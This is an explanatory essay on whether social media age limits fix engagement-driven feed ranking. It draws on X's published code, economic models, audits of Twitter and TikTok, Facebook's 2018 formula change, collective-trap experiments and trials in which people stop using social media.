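# Do social media age limits correct engagement-driven ranking?

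## How does a feed decide what to show, and what goes wrong?

Social media services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X show each user a feed, which is a stream of posts and videos that software has selected and ordered for that person. The software, called a recommender system, works mostly by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. It puts the posts with the most expected engagement near the top.

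Critics blame engagement-driven ranking for harms, particularly to children, and governments have responded mainly by limiting who may use the services. Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts on the major platforms. The UK has codes of practice on what services may show children and plans an under-16 ban. Several US states have laws about age or feeds. A law can keep a fourteen-year-old off a service without changing how the service ranks posts, so judging any of these measures requires some knowledge of what the ranking does.

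### The ranking pipeline

X, formerly Twitter, has the easiest feed to examine because the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number at about 1,700. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts that the system finds by modelling the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old or that the user has already seen.

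A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen of these actions in the documentation for its May 2026 code release. They include liking, replying, reposting, watching the video and dwelling on the post, as well as negative ones such as muting the author or tapping "not interested".

To put posts in order, the system has to combine each post's fifteen probabilities into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Unfriendly reactions get negative weights. This sum is the system's ranking objective, the quantity a recommender maximises. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a standard design of the kind most major platforms use (*Twitter showed us its algorithm.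 What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

A small example shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose a platform ranks by this formula, where P(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like the post, and so on:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) + 20 × P(reshare)

All the numbers here are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
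| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heated argument | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| Extreme-diet video | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.08 |

The argument comes first and the photo last, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo as the argument. If every weight were 1 and the predictions stayed the same, the photo would lead with a score of 0.32, followed by the argument at 0.17 and the diet video at 0.15. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, from setting how much each reaction counts, which is a judgment the platform makes. They also point out that adding the weighted predictions together makes every action exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. In the invented formula, one expected reshare raises a post's score as much as twenty expected likes, whatever else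 the post lacks.

After the initial ranking, X lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the feed, for variety, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If a rule like that cut the heated argument's score by 30%, to about 1.02, the diet video would rank first. The software then takes the top posts, checks them again for spam and gore, and adds advertisements.

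The user's taps and pauses are added to the history the model uses to make its next predictions, so someone who watches one diet video to the end is probably more likely to be shown another. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model this loop between ranking and behaviour formally in *Ranking for Engagement*. People who post are also part of the loop, since they can see which posts spread and make more like them. Narayanan considers the loop one of the main things an outsider would need to understand, and thinks published code can't reveal it.

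### Why engagement and value come apart

Most platform revenue comes from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes, and advertising pays better when people stay and click. This gives platforms a financial reason to rank posts by engagement, but the problem would not disappear if they stopped caring about revenue. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and shows that it can still make them miserable if it judges their happiness by their behaviour.

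Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which grabs the next item if it appeals, and a considered self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. Each item is worth *v* on average to the considered self, but takes time the user could spend on something else worth *W*. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it wants to leave, but with probability *p* the impulsive self carries on to the next item anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

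A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The expected number of items is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

as long as that comes out positive. If it would be negative, the considered self sees this coming and doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, values chosen only to give round results. With no impulsive pull (p = 0), the average session lasts five items and is worth 5 to the user. At p = 0.5 it lasts six items and is worth 4, and at p = 0.8 it lasts nine items and is worth 1. When p reaches five-sixths, the session has doubled to ten items and is worth nothing. If p rises slightly further, the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. If it had instead kept p at zero and found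 content that held the considered self's interest for longer, with q = 0.9, the average session would also last ten items but be worth 10, and session length alone would not distinguish this feed from the one worth nothing.

Engagement can still be a reasonable measure for some content, just as a host who keeps refilling a salad bowl does no harm. The model also allows for items that are both more tempting and more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before diverging. The model is stylised. It assumes that items are drawn independently, that the user knows the averages, and which of the user's selves is right. It therefore shows that a well-meaning platform can go wrong in this way, but how often real feeds do is an empirical question.

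### What an audit of Twitter found

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in February 2023 about tweets the feed picked for them. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. The 806 participants were adults in the United States, and some took part more than once, giving 1,730 usable responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, as a chronological baseline. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. That last answer is a stated preference, meaning what users say they want rather than what their behaviour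 suggests.

The table shows the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological baseline in standard deviations, which measure how much answers ordinarily vary between participants.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
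| Reader's feeling about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the engagement feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. People liked the political tweets in the engagement feed less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking keeps users on the site longer. The chips model would predict roughly this pattern.

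The row for all tweets shows that participants slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so the audit doesn't support the stronger claim that these feeds mostly show people things they'd rather not see. The mismatch it found between the ranking and participants' preferences was in political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also tried an alternative, re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference and keeping the top ten. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell relative to the engagement feed. There was a catch, though. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility aimed at the other side stayed about where it was. Breaking ties against hostile tweets avoided most of this. A pool of twenty tweets is also very small, and half of it came from the engagement ranking to begin with, so the test says little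 about what a platform could do with its full stock of posts. (A newer experiment, which Northwestern University (2026) describes, put a re-ranked feed in front of people for two months, and it cut their exposure to toxic posts without spoiling their enjoyment.)

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole and included nobody under 18. The audit also recorded each feed at only a single moment. It provides evidence about what engagement ranking selects, but only indirect evidence about how that selection affects teenagers.

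### Facebook changes its weights, 2018

By then, Facebook had already changed its formula, in what amounted to a large unplanned experiment. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that Facebook also made the change because it was worried about a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

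Facebook assigned points to interactions and arranged the feed to maximize the total. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned thirty. Facebook multiplied these points based on how close the two people interacting were. The angry face was one of the five-point reactions (Nieman Lab, 2021).

Time on the platform did fall, as Zuckerberg had said it would, and the decline in comments slowed. But many users told Facebook's data scientists in a survey that summer that their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his company's most divisive material was now what spread. A political party in Poland told Facebook researchers that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. Facebook staff concluded in internal memos that misinformation and violent content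 were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula rewarded heavily.

Much of this is testimony from people with something at stake. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and the party was explaining away its own conduct. Facebook's spokesman had a fair point when he replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". Better evidence comes from Facebook's partial reversal of the change. One component boosted posts that people further down a chain of shares would probably reshare or comment on. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health topics also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that reduction in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing, but according to a memo by the team's leader, he would not launch anything with "a material tradeoff" in meaningful social interactions. *How Facebook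 Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, reports that Facebook had also cut reaction emojis to between zero and two points by September 2020.

Facebook gave up some viewing time, at least partly for the sake of well-being, and prioritized another kind of engagement instead. Anger turned out to be an easy way to increase that engagement too, which suggests that time spent is not the only problem.

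### What platforms rank for in 2026

In 2026 X rebuilt its ranking around a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) based on Grok, its own language model, and said it had removed every hand-engineered feature. The final step is still a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as replies. In August the company published more of the code, including the systems that filter out problem posts (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*, 2026). The weights it published that month cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Li and Gao ran the new weights through a simulation of the 2023 system and found that the order of posts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings.

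The weights have kept changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December, when a predicted like was worth 0.708. If that's right, X now gives more weight to a signal that comes close to a stated preference.

In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula apparently ignored whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, because rewarding pauses favours things people can't help staring at. But X's 2026 list of predictions includes dwelling on a post. In October Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article may well be a better sign of value than a like, but it is still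 behaviour, so the chips problem applies to it.

Outsiders know much less about the other platforms, most of which keep their designs confidential. According to press reports from 2021, TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has told investors that it is merging large language models with its recommendation systems, but that doesn't show what the predictions are for. X has published more, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in its 2025 release where the running system depended on an unpublished model, list or setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The claim that large platforms other than X still rank mainly for engagement is therefore a fairly safe inference from older documents and from how those platforms earn money.

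### Where a rule can act

Suppose the three invented posts could appear in a fourteen-year-old girl's feed. A legislator who wants to protect her can intervene at four levels: access, content, features and the ranking objective.

An access restriction limits who may use a service or hold an account on it. If it works, she gets no personalised feed, so none of the three posts reaches her that way. Her seventeen-year-old brother still gets the heated argument first and the diet video second.

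With a content filter, the platform removes or demotes listed kinds of material and ranks the rest as before. This removes or demotes the diet video for her and perhaps for him. The argument, at 1.45, still ranks above the friend's photo, at 0.50, and a harmful video that doesn't fit the list keeps its score.

Feature restrictions remove design elements such as autoplay, infinite scroll or the personalised feed itself. Without autoplay, the three scores stay the same, but the girl has to choose to watch the next video, which should lower *p* in the chips model. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on what is in the feed. Switching off the personalised feed is a bigger change, because the score stops mattering for the users it covers. They might simply see the newest posts first, while the platform continues to maximise the same thing for everyone else.

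An objective-level correction changes what the recommender maximises. The platform could set different weights, or predict something other than engagement, such as whether the girl would later say she was glad to have seen the post. Facebook's 2018 overhaul also changed the objective, so a rule that changes the objective could still make it worse.

A legislature can write an age limit that applies only to services with certain design features, so a platform can avoid the ban by dropping those features. Such a law restricts access, but a platform that wants to keep its teenage users may change its feed in response.

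## What would count as correcting the failure?

People who argue about age limits often have different ideas of what "correct" means. If any change of objective counted, Facebook's 2018 overhaul would qualify, even though many users liked their feeds less afterwards. A standard based only on harm to children could be met by a ban that made fourteen-year-olds safer but left the feed unchanged for everyone else. Four tests cover most of the disagreement.

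Under the objective test, a measure passes if it changes what the recommender maximises. A new model that predicts the same actions and gives them the same weights doesn't pass. New weights do in principle, but some changes, like X's cut to the value of a reply in August 2026, seem to leave the order of posts almost as it was, so assessing them means checking whether different posts reach the top. An ordinary age limit fails the objective test. Tech Policy Press' *To curb online harm to children tax amplification* criticises bans for leaving "the optimization function untouched", since a platform can obey one perfectly and run the same recommender for everyone who remains.

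The remaining-user test concerns harm to people who still see the feed after the measure takes effect. With a ban on under-sixteens, they include the seventeen-year-old brother from the earlier example, his parents, and any fourteen-year-old who lied about her age. The Live Science opinion piece *Before we ban kids from social media completely* argues that infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic feeds affect every user. That may be right, but if each child is harmed more than each adult, keeping children out prevents a larger share of the harm than their share of users.

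A measure passes the incentive test if it means the company would earn more, or lose less, by ranking differently. A fine for hosting under-16s mainly gives the company a reason to check ages.

To count as durable, a change must survive once attention moves elsewhere. Clements (2026), in *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, an opinion piece in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, calls a ban an "exhaustible resource". It can suspend a behaviour while governments bring in education and regulation, but once people learn to get round it, they are unlikely to take it seriously again.

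A measure can pass one test and fail another. If a law removed autoplay and teenagers slept better, harm would fall while the ranking objective stayed the same. Of the four tests, only harm matters for its own sake, and the other three mostly help us judge whether a fall in harm will spread and last.

### The drinking-age comparison

At the end of July 2026, Australia's online safety regulator published the first data from a long-term study of the ban. In three months, the share of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using social media at all had fallen from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*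 (2026).

On one view, the failure with social media was that children had access to a product unsuitable for them, and limiting access corrects it even if the product stays the same. The comparison with a legal drinking age makes this view more plausible than it may sound. That law rests on a judgment that alcohol is worse for the young and that adults can decide for themselves. Few people would call it a failure because breweries go on making the same beer, or because some fifteen-year-olds get hold of it.

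Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Bans Fail*, a survey study of Australian teenagers, that governments enforce alcohol and tobacco limits at a physical point of sale, whereas a teenager can reach social media from any device at any time. Governments also tax alcohol and restrict how shops and bars sell it to adults. The comparison with alcohol is therefore a reason to combine an age limit with rules for the platforms.

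A more basic reply is that a feed, unlike alcohol, adapts to the person using it, because the platform picks the next post based on what held their attention. This difference matters most for children who get round the ban. A fifteen-year-old who sneaks a beer drinks what an adult would drink. But if she opens an account with a false birth date, the recommender fits the feed to her own taps and pauses, and the platform may not apply its protections for teenagers because it takes her for an adult.

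But the reply has little force for a child who really does stay off, because a feed can't adapt to someone who never opens it. It also doesn't show that the feed gets worse for everyone else. When younger users leave, the model trains on an older group and its predictions shift, but the weights on those predictions stay the same, and nothing in the mechanism implies more harm to adults than before. Drinks companies also learn about their customers, through sales figures and market research, though more slowly and without tailoring the product to each drinker. Learning can even help, if the system learns which posts a user is glad to have seen. The trouble comes from learning how to increase engagement, so the reply is a version of the objective test. It shows that a ban leaves an active problem behind, which the beer comparison hides, but it leaves the case for protecting the excluded children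 largely intact.

### The collective trap

Another defence of bans is that the failure lies in everyone being on the service at once. A girl may stay on Instagram mainly because her friends are there, and they may stay for the same reason. They might all prefer that none of them had it, but none of them can bring that about by leaving.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among US college students in the summer of 2023. Set a student's well-being at zero for a world in which nobody uses TikTok. Let *u*(1) be her well-being when she uses it along with everyone else, and *u*(0) her well-being when everyone uses it except her. She is in a trap if

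*u*(0) < *u*(1) < 0

The student uses the app because being left out is worse, but she would be better off if the app didn't exist. This can be true even of a student with perfect self-control, unlike in the chips model, where an impulsive self overrides the considered one.

The experiment had three main steps for people who already used the apps, and its main sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first responded to a series of money offers, which narrowed down how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would later draw a random offer for any student selected to take part, and the student would receive it only if their earlier answers showed it was enough. Because the offer was random, a student who exaggerated couldn't raise it and could lose a deal they wanted.

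Next, students gave their price again, this time supposing that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate too. In the last step, they chose for everyone whether to deactivate all the participating accounts, including their own, or leave them on, and said how much money they would give up or require. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for the loss, so that concern for them would influence the choice less.

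| Current users' answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others have the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

These sums also give a rough dollar estimate of the harm from being left out. The average TikTok user was $24 worse off than with no TikTok on campus, and quitting alone would have left them another $55 worse off, which puts *u*(0) at about −$79. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average for the others to stop, which is at least roughly similar. Users of map apps, which the researchers included as a comparison, wanted payment to give them up whether they did so alone or together.

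The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where fewer than half of users would have paid and the median user wanted to be paid about $10 to take part. But when the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the app, the order reversed, with 57% of Instagram users and only 33% of TikTok users saying yes. The campus-wide deactivation also never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Students in the Instagram part had estimated a 45% chance, on average, that it would happen, so they considered it possible. Only about half of the users who started the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and all of them were adults.

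If fourteen-year-olds are in a similar position, a ban could help them in a way that better ranking can't. Even if a feed served every user's considered wishes, a child whose parents said no would still be left out. Tech Policy Press criticizes an age limit as a "quantity cap" on the consumer side of the market, but in a trap the number of users is part of the harm. This is probably the strongest case for calling an access limit a correction in its own right.

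The trap is a separate failure from the one in the ranking, though, and can occur in products that have no recommender. In a smaller survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who owned a luxury brand would prefer a world without it. *Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2026) reports that harm to non-users was pervasive across 25 product markets. A chronological feed could therefore trap people too, if all their friends were on it. Some apps may well have both failures. Among TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app, 40% mentioned fear of missing out when explaining why they stayed, and 33% mentioned addiction, which is closer to the chips model. On Instagram the figures were 76% and 11%. A ban that freed children from the trap would leave the ranking failure in place for everyone still using the service.

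In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) count the trap as an additional reason for age limits, but they think it most directly supports regulating design and algorithms. A company can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away. The brief's example is X, which blocks people without an account from reading full threads.

To end the trap, a ban also has to get most of a child's friends off the service and keep them off. In the experiment, the average user still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the researchers were supposedly asking everyone else to leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore suspect that moving everyone to a lower level of use once would not be enough, because people would still have their own reasons to go back. If most children ignore the ban, those who obey end up at *u*(0), the worst position in the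 model.

*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the Australian study, reports that teenagers wanted two in three of their peers to comply before they would, and that compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from about 25% to 5% within two months. (Bursztyn runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to bans.) Clements cites this work to argue that bans lose their effect without support from social norms. But a ban could still succeed if strict enforcement first raised compliance, because teenagers who would comply if most of their friends did might then stay off. The students' $39 makes that less certain, although a request to quit has less influence than a friend actually leaving.

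### Do failures of deployed AI get corrected?

AI safety researchers worry about systems that optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want. Recommenders that maximise engagement are a clear example, and billions of people have used them for years. They therefore bear on the common reassurance that failures of deployed AI will surface early, while the stakes are fairly low, and that companies and governments will then correct them.

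Facebook's own staff documented problems with the 2018 formula, and the company later reversed part of it. Whether anyone has corrected the failure depends on whether keeping people away from a faulty system counts as correcting it. For some purposes it should, because a society that moves its children away from a danger has responded to that danger. But keeping people away works only when the harm comes from their own use of the system. It would do little to protect someone whose employer or bank relied on a faulty AI system, and the trap experiment suggests that even social media harms some people who don't use it.

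The table sets out which observations would favour each reading.

| Test | Favours "corrected" | Favours "contained" |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Platforms maximise something else, and different posts reach the top | Posts rank as before for everyone still on the service |
| Remaining users | Older teenagers and adults come to less harm | Harm falls only among the children a ban keeps out |
| Incentive | A platform does better by ranking differently | A platform does better only by checking ages |
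| Durability | The change survives a drop in engagement or a new owner | The benefit lasts only as long as strict enforcement |

If under-16s stay on in similar numbers and see much the same feed, neither reading holds, and the failure is known but continues. The result could also be mixed. For example, a platform might drop autoplay and harm might fall for everyone, while the ranking objective stays the same. That should count in favour of the reassuring claim because people would be safer, but only weakly, since the recommender would still favour whatever holds attention and the next new feature could undo the gain.

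Recommenders are also a hard case for the claim because companies make money from engagement. When a fault crashes its app, a company has a strong incentive to fix it and usually does so within hours. Slow or partial correction of engagement ranking would therefore be poor evidence about AI failures that cost the developer money, though better evidence about those it profits from.

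## Which harms to children come from ranking?

Supporters of age limits tend to cite all the dangers of social media together. Ranking causes some of them, contributes to others and has almost nothing to do with the rest. For example, a stranger could still message a fourteen-year-old girl even if her feed showed her exactly what she would want on reflection.

### Four channels of harm

Ranking harms children most directly when a recommender shows them harmful posts. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asked 11- to 17-year-olds in late 2025 about one occasion when they saw harmful content. Its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports that 35% saw it while scrolling their feed, 21% in someone's comments, 13% in an online game and 10% in a group chat. Only 1% had searched for it on purpose, according to the Lisbon Council's *Functionalities Linked to Exposure of Harmful Content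 (11-17years old)*, a chart of the same survey.

The feed is therefore the most common route, but it accounts for only about a third of these occasions. It seems to matter more for posts about suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders. *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) surveyed 1,825 teenagers for the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns against such material. About 60% of those who had seen such posts recalled seeing them in a recommender feed, twice as many as recalled seeing them in comments.

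Contact from strangers mostly comes through messages. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), an essay by two prominent advocates of age limits, cites an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. It also cites Snapchat staff, who in 2022 were seeing about 10,000 user reports of sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) a month. Software plays some part, because platforms suggest new friends to children. To address this, Ofcom demanded in March 2026 that platforms limit those suggestions and provide settings that stop unknown adults from contacting children, neither of which changes how a feed ranks posts. Snapchat's owner agreed to both, according to Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026).

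The two channels sometimes combine. *When the Algorithm Finds You First*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes feeds that lead teenagers from ordinary questions about dating or fitness towards extremist communities, where they may meet recruiters.

Abuse by peers depends even less on a recommender. Bullying was the most common kind of harmful content in Ofcom's survey, at 62%, up from 58% before the UK's child safety duties took effect. A feed can spread a humiliating video well beyond one school, but classmates can also be cruel in an unranked group chat. A quarter of children said they had seen harmful content on WhatsApp.

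The last way ranking can harm children is by taking up their time. Ofcom found that 8- to 14-year-olds spend almost two hours a day on social media and video services, and Haidt and Rausch cite a survey in which 45% of US teenagers said social media hurt their sleep. Ranking contributes, since Twitter's own experiments found that it keeps people on the site longer, but so do autoplay, notifications and friends who are still awake. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a set of pilots for the UK's technology department, tested three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds for a month. In interviews, families linked a curfew from 9pm to 7am with the most consistent improvements in sleep, even though the feeds were unchanged and many teenagers scrolled earlier in the evening instead.

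The table shows which kinds of rule could plausibly reach each channel if platforms and children complied.

| Harm | Access limit | Content filter | Feature restriction | New ranking objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts in the feed | Yes | Partly, for listed kinds | Yes, if it removes the personalised feed | Yes, if the new measure counts against them |
| Contact from strangers | Yes, on services it covers | Barely | Yes, through message settings and friend suggestions | Barely |
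| Abuse by peers | Partly, since it can move to chats and games | Partly, in public comments | Partly | A little, by spreading hostile posts less |
| Lost sleep and time | Yes, unless another screen replaces it | No | Yes, through curfews or no autoplay | Partly |

### Audits with simulated teenagers

Researchers test what a recommender shows a child by opening accounts with a child's age, scrolling, and counting the harmful posts. The results depend heavily on how they use the accounts.

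Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) used French teenage accounts that signalled an interest in sadness or mental health. TikTok drew the accounts into depressive content in less than an hour and showed them videos that romanticised suicide within three to four hours. The study used only three accounts, according to Amnesty International's *TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people*.

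The charity audit with the most alarming figures is the Molly Rose Foundation's August 2025 test of Instagram and TikTok, which used accounts in the name of a 15-year-old girl. The charity judged 97% of 300 Instagram Reels and 96% of 242 TikToks harmful, according to CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children with self-harm and suicide* (2025). But the accounts had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Suicide and self-harm content still recommended at industrial scale*. The result therefore shows what the platforms can recommend to a girl who lingers on such posts, not what the average 15-year-old sees.

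Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested how a user's behaviour affects what TikTok recommends. They ran 30 new accounts for seven days, using language models to control how each one responded, and collected 8,727 recommended videos. Some accounts engaged with mental-health videos, some avoided them and others watched passively. Mental-health content rose to about 45% of daily recommendations for the accounts that engaged, against 11–20% for the rest, including those that avoided it. This is probably the best recent evidence on how ranking responds to engagement, because the accounts differed only in their behaviour and opening search. However, much of the mental-health content may have been harmless or even supportive, and the share that was potentially harmful stayed low.

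In the largest of these audits, however, Saffari and Pierri (2026) conclude that search, rather than amplification by the recommender, was the main pathway to harm. Their paper, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. When 13-year-old accounts only scrolled, about a quarter of the videos counted as harmful, most often because they were sexually suggestive. When accounts searched for words linked to harm, the share across all ages was 35–56%, and it fell back as soon as they returned to scrolling.

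That conclusion describes how concentrated the harm was, but it doesn't show how children usually encounter it. The researchers scripted the searches, with terms such as "casino", "blood" and "underwear", whereas almost no children in Ofcom's survey had searched for the harmful content they remembered. The accounts also scrolled at least once a second, so the recommender had very little viewing behaviour to learn from. The audit therefore probably measured the mix TikTok offers a user it has almost no data on. If so, its results are compatible with those of Jamie and colleagues, whose accounts gave the recommender a week of behaviour to learn from.

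Saffari and Pierri also used Google's Gemini model to label a sample of the videos. Its agreement with human labels was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Audits disagree about how much a child's stated age changes what TikTok shows them. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso et al., 2025) found little difference between what youth and adult accounts saw across more than 7,000 videos. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula et al., 2025) found that accounts with a stated age of 13 met harmful content more often than those with a stated age of 18. People assessed all 3,000 videos in that study by hand. In June 2026 the campaign group People vs Big Tech (2026) switched on TikTok's Restricted Mode for four UK accounts with a stated age of 13, and still found posts that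 romanticised suicide. A child who claims to be older may therefore lose less protection in their feed than one would expect.

More basically, none of these audits compares the ranked feed with an unranked one for the same account. Milli and colleagues made that comparison for adults on Twitter. Without it, we can't tell whether a harmful video is in the feed because the ranking favoured it or because the platform is full of such videos. For instance, harmful videos were most common on the Italian accounts, but the excess came from videos that TikTok served only in Italy, which could reflect what people post there or weaker moderation in Italian.

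The Molly Rose Foundation's survey also suggests that engagement ranking alone doesn't explain how much high-risk content teenagers see. Among those who spent between 30 minutes and two hours a day on a given service, 30% of TikTok users had seen such content in the past week, compared with 13% on Instagram and 7% on YouTube. All three services have personalised feeds, so moderation, the supply of videos and the details of each ranking probably matter a great deal too.

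### What happens when people leave

People who leave social media feel slightly better on average, as we would expect if it harms them. The table gives the main results in standard deviations. An improvement of 0.25 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and an improvement of 0.06 would move them to about the 52nd.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments run before the 2020 US election. The other rows come from three reviews, each pooling many smaller trials. One is *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), and Haidt and Rausch report the results of the other two.

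| Evidence | Outcome | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, six weeks off Facebook | Emotional state | 0.06 |
| Christopher Ferguson's review of 27 experiments | Mixed well-being measures | 0.09, could be zero |
| Review of 32 trials, 5,544 people | Depression | 0.19 |
| Same review | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| May and colleagues, 10 trials, 1,491 people | Depression | 0.25 |

Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson mixed short breaks with longer ones. In a reanalysis they cite, breaks of under a week made people feel worse by 0.175, perhaps because of something like withdrawal, while longer breaks made them feel better by 0.156. That is plausible, but analysts who split the data after seeing the overall result have some freedom to choose a split that suits them. Participants in all these trials also know they have quit, and many will have heard that quitting should help.

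Small average effects can still matter. Haidt and Rausch take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score under 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone improved by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would drop by about a third, to about 5.0%. The drop depends heavily on the effect size, and with the 0.06 estimated by Allcott and colleagues it would be only about a ninth. Both calculations assume that people near the threshold benefit as much as everyone else.

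None of this isolates the effect of ranking, because quitting removes everything at once. If the fourteen-year-old girl deactivates Instagram, she loses the diet video, the stranger's messages and her classmates' comments, and she gains some free time. Her mood might improve just as much whether the feed had caused all of the harm or none of it. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to leave her on Instagram and change only the order of the posts.

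These trials also don't test a ban. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they study people who quit for a few weeks after years of use, while their friends carry on. A ban is meant to keep children and their friends from joining for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so during three weeks without Instagram. If she leaves alone, she may also be left out, which a ban that worked would largely prevent. Small effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence against a ban, but Felton's point isn't evidence that a ban would have large effects. The benefits of leaving could also fade as people get used to being off social media.

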